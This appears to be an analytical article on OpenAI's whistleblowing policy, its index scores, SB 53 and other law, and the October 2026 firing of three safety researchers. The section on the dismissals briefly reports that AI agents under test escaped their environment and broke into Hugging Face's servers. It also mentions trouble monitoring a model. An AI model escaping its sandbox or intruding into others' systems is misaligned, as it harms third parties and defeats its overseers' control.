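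Conversely, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 10 for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, but the policy doesn't contain one, as AIWI noted. The Institute may have relied on its survey, in which OpenAI said that its investigators can act independently in cases involving senior management. But OpenAI had said the same in the previous survey, when it scored 5. The two items belong to the same group, so changing the anonymity score from 0 to 10 and the executive-channel score from 10 to 0 would leave the total unchanged.

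Other scores look too generous. OpenAI got 10 each for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, though neither commitment covers AI Safety Concerns. It also got 10 for confidentiality, though AIWI considers confidentiality a remaining gap.

The score for protecting public disclosure has at least become more realistic. The 2024 policy scored 10 even though it didn't mention public disclosure, probably because OpenAI had claimed "Full" protection in the survey. The 2026 policy scored 5, which is about right for an employee in Dublin but too high for one in San Francisco.

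### Why Anthropic's narrower policy scored higher

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. Anthropic handles other misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, under policies it has not published. OpenAI's policy covers all of these subjects in one public document. AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive in a comparison of what companies had published. The Information similarly reported that OpenAI had gone further than Anthropic.

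The index, however, gives very little weight to the range of concerns staff can report. OpenAI beat Anthropic by 10 to 7 on that item, a lead worth less than a tenth of a point in the overall score. The four AI safety items together count as much as the eight on reporting channels, and Anthropic got full marks on all four. If every item counted equally, Anthropic would have 170 points out of 290 and OpenAI 169.

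The Institute also used different evidence. It counted survey answers as well as public documents, which is how Google scored 5.6 without a public whistleblowing policy. It scored a version of Anthropic's policy from March 2026, two months after AIWI's verdict.

OpenAI lost most of its AI safety points on two items. It scored 2 on one of them, protecting people who report that the company misled outside evaluators, regulators or the public about AI risks. This seems fair, because OpenAI did not select misleading communications about AI capabilities when the survey asked which concerns its policy explicitly covers. An employee could still report a misleading statement that broke the law, but might not know where to report one that was merely selective.

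OpenAI's score of 0 on the other item, protecting reports about AI risk to regulators and specialist AI safety bodies, is too harsh. The policy doesn't name any specialist body, but it protects reports to regulators and directs staff to a state hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues. The 2024 policy named fewer authorities and got 10. If it got 10 on this item again, OpenAI would score about 5.9 overall and overtake Anthropic, so the order of the top three companies means little.

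A good score also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Meta scored 4.7, close to the top scores, while enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company. Under an emergency arbitration ruling, she faces a $50,000 fine each time she promotes the book or disparages Meta.

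## How well is an employee who speaks up protected in law and in practice?

OpenAI employees in California whose work concerns severe risks have fairly strong legal protection if they warn a manager or a government agency about such a risk. Employees in other jobs have less, and anyone who takes the same warning to a journalist or an outside researcher has very little. It is harder to tell how OpenAI treats employees who speak up in practice. The best-known case, the firing of three safety researchers in October 2026, is still in dispute, and most of the facts that would settle it are private.

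### Why the policy may not be enforceable

Most private employees in the United States work at will, which means the employer can dismiss them at any time, for no reason or for any reason the law doesn't forbid. A whistleblower statute makes retaliation one of the forbidden reasons. A company policy doesn't do that by itself, and an employee can usually sue her employer for breaking a policy only if the policy is part of her contract.

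AIWI explains that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. Contracts at American technology companies usually contain such a disclaimer. AIWI found no binding language in OpenAI's 2026 policy that would extend the ban on retaliation beyond existing statutes, and no notice to staff that the promise not to retaliate may be voluntary. California courts sometimes treat an employer's written policies as an implied contract, but a signed at-will agreement normally defeats that argument.

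The promise still has some value. A manager who breaks it risks discipline, and an employee who sues under a statute can point to the policy as evidence that the company ignored its own rules.

To win a retaliation case, an employee has to show why the company acted against her, and she may have trouble getting the evidence. The best evidence is often what managers wrote to each other. If company lawyers took part in those discussions, OpenAI may be able to keep some of them out of court by claiming attorney-client privilege. One of the teams that investigates Misconduct reports is Security Legal, and AIWI notes that OpenAI gives no assurance that it won't claim privilege over discussions of reports and investigations.

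### The federal gap for internal reports

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and entitles them to double their lost pay. Paul Somers, a vice president at the data-centre company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law. The company fired him before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank didn't protect him from retaliation, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC.

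If an OpenAI employee believes the company is misleading investors about a model's safety and loses her job after reporting it only through the Integrity Line, she can't use Dodd-Frank, but she probably can if she also reported it to the SEC before OpenAI retaliated. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects internal reports, but mainly at publicly traded companies. Neither law helps someone whose concern has nothing to do with securities or fraud.

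OpenAI "strongly" encourages staff to raise concerns internally but doesn't require them to do so first, so they can contact both the company and the SEC on the same day.

AIWI also cites research by Kohn and others on corporate retaliation cases under federal law. In more than nine out of ten of those cases, the whistleblower had reported internally. Most people who report anything probably start with their employer, so internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if external reports were just as risky.

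### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, protects internal reports as well as reports to government. It applies to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. This includes a researcher who tests whether models can help build weapons, but not a recruiter who overhears that researcher's worries. Many engineers fall in between, and courts have not yet settled which of them are covered.

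A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things: that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. For a risk to count as catastrophic, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

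- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower than OpenAI's category of AI Safety Concerns, which includes biased outputs and privacy violations. An employee who warned that a chatbot was encouraging some users to harm themselves would be raising an AI Safety Concern, but probably not reporting a catastrophic risk under the law.

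California already had a general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to the government or to a superior. The recruiter could rely on that law if she reported that OpenAI had violated SB 53. SB 53 mainly adds protection for warnings about catastrophic dangers that may be legal, the gap the Right to Warn signatories complained about. This protection applies only to covered employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not extend to reports made to the press or independent research organisations.

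SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. For example, if an engineer raised a concern in March and got a poor rating in June, OpenAI would have to justify the rating in court once she had linked it to her report.

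Finally, large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it for a concern under the act. AIWI considers that OpenAI's policy meets the law's core structural requirements: an anonymous channel, a ban on retaliation, and a right to report externally. It lists four duties that the policy doesn't mention:

1. Monthly updates during an investigation. OpenAI commits to one update within 30 days, so in a four-month investigation an employee could be entitled to several updates that the policy doesn't promise.
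2. Quarterly reports to officers and directors about the concerns raised and the company's response.
3. Notice to employees of their rights under the act. AIWI describes this as an annual notice that must also be on permanent display, although the statute accepts either a permanent workplace notice or a yearly written one.
4. A separate route for allegations against senior leaders. The statute does this by keeping accused officers and directors out of the quarterly reports about them.

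As AIWI acknowledges, OpenAI may do all of this without mentioning it in the policy, and SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to list these duties in this document. But someone who hears nothing after the first update wouldn't learn from the policy that the law may entitle her to another.

AIWI was also encouraged that OpenAI lets all its personnel use the anonymous channel, which suggested to AIWI that the company regards every employee as covered by SB 53. That reading may be too generous, because a company can open a hotline to everyone without accepting that everyone has rights under the statute. A court would look at the employee's job to decide who is covered.

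### The governance framework and the federal bill

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains no commitment on whistleblowing or retaliation. It may still help a whistleblower indirectly, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. OpenAI says in the framework that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. An employee who reported that OpenAI had deployed such a model would therefore be reporting a possible violation of SB 53, and wouldn't have to show that a catastrophe was likely.

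A breach of the Preparedness Framework alone may not violate SB 53, because OpenAI keeps that framework as a separate document, partly to cover practices that go beyond its legal obligations. An employee would do better to cite the governance framework where both apply.

According to its governance framework, OpenAI monitors internal activity for anomalies to guard against insider threats. An employee who suddenly opens dozens of files to gather evidence for a report could look much like one who is stealing them.

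Covered employees outside California would gain most from the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide, including those who report only internally. It would cover reports of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. Congress had not enacted the bill when AIWI published its assessment on January 27, 2026.

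### The October 2026 dismissals

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical point of contact for METR. Mikita Balesni, another researcher, also worked on OpenAI's investigation. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

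The *Wall Street Journal* reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety team members. The company responded that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

A week later the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to do things that had been normal until then, such as disagree openly and draw on independent safety organisations. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside auditors and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. They also denied leaking information for a September 1 article in The Information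 about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

Each of them also gave an individual account:

- Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
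- Wang said OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do.
- Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI monitorable, and the letter states that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

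OpenAI responded on October 9 that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had disclosed (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, which partly addressed the researchers' fear that their dismissal would become an excuse to end such work.

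Korbak says METR was the reason he heard for the dismissals. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but Forlini reports that it didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. These accounts may be compatible. OpenAI could have objected to something Korbak sent METR, or to how he sent it, without objecting to his working with METR. It could also have had other conduct in mind.

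### How the policy applies to the case

On a quick reading, the policy favours OpenAI if an employee talks to METR. Its protection for external reports wouldn't cover the conversation, because OpenAI counts only government bodies as outside authorities. The policy also lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as Misconduct, and METR is a third party.

But OpenAI had brought METR in, and Korbak was its technical contact, so OpenAI must have authorised him to tell METR a good deal. It matters whether he went beyond that, but the policy is little help in finding out. It doesn't say who can approve a disclosure to an outside evaluator, or how much an employee assigned to deal with one may share, though other internal rules may cover this. OpenAI calls its rules clear, while the researchers write that if conduct "considered normal last month" is now grounds for dismissal, nobody at the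 company can know what is allowed. Their argument is strong if staff had been relying on informal habits that managers knew about and accepted, but much weaker if OpenAI had written rules about what METR could see and Korbak broke them.

Wang's case depends on different parts of the policy, which lists "improper system access" and misuse of personnel data as Misconduct. Her explanation accounts for why she could open the executive's mailbox. The case would also depend on whether she opened it after the recruiting work had ended, and for what purpose.

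The ban on retaliation could apply to all three. It protects anyone who raises a concern in good faith, and since OpenAI tells staff to raise AI Safety Concerns in ordinary discussions first, the three probably didn't need to file a formal report to qualify. But raising a concern doesn't excuse a breach of security rules, so the issue is whether OpenAI dismissed them because of what they had said. Its motives could have been mixed. A company might discover a real but minor violation and dismiss the employee for it because they had become a nuisance.

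SB 53 has a test for dismissals with mixed motives, and the three dismissed employees might well be covered if they worked in California. But their contact with METR wouldn't count as a protected report, because METR isn't one of the recipients the statute covers. They would have to show that they had warned a manager or an authority about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and that the warning contributed to their dismissals.

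The policy largely doesn't cover the researchers' concern about the effect on their former colleagues. OpenAI's definition of retaliation depends on motive, so a justified dismissal doesn't count as retaliation even if it frightens everyone else. Such a dismissal could still stop people from using the Integrity Line, particularly if they know only that three outspoken colleagues were gone within a week.

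OpenAI could have reduced that fear by giving the three a written explanation, but the policy doesn't promise accused employees written reasons or an appeal. It does commit the company to treating both the people who report and the people they accuse fairly, and it describes interviews with those involved. If Korbak's account of the meeting is accurate, OpenAI may have treated him harshly without breaking any procedure in the policy.

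Neither side has made enough public to settle the dispute. The public doesn't know exactly what information the three shared and with whom, which rules OpenAI concluded they had broken, or whether any of them had used the Integrity Line. OpenAI may be withholding details to protect people's privacy. Its statement praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas", but this is weak evidence that it didn't fire them for speaking up, because any company facing such an accusation would have reason to say something similar. The different reasons given to Korbak and Wang are also weak evidence either way, because they would fit both OpenAI finding separate violations and OpenAI looking for pretexts, which is what the three allege, according to NPR.

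It is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee has replied to the researchers' letter. None of the three researchers appears to have sued. Constantin (2026) reported on October 31, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight exists. Their letter can't compel him to do either.

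### An earlier dismissal

OpenAI had faced a similar suspicion at the start of the year, when it fired Ryan Beiermeister after a leave of absence. She was a senior safety executive who had opposed its decision to allow adult content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee on the basis of sex. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, says she denies this.

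As in October, an outsider would need the investigation file to judge whether OpenAI fired her for opposing the plan. Executives often oppose product decisions and keep their jobs, so her opposition alone doesn't show that this was the reason, and a discrimination complaint doesn't rule it out.

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index in June, so OpenAI's score for protection against retaliation doesn't reflect the October dismissals.
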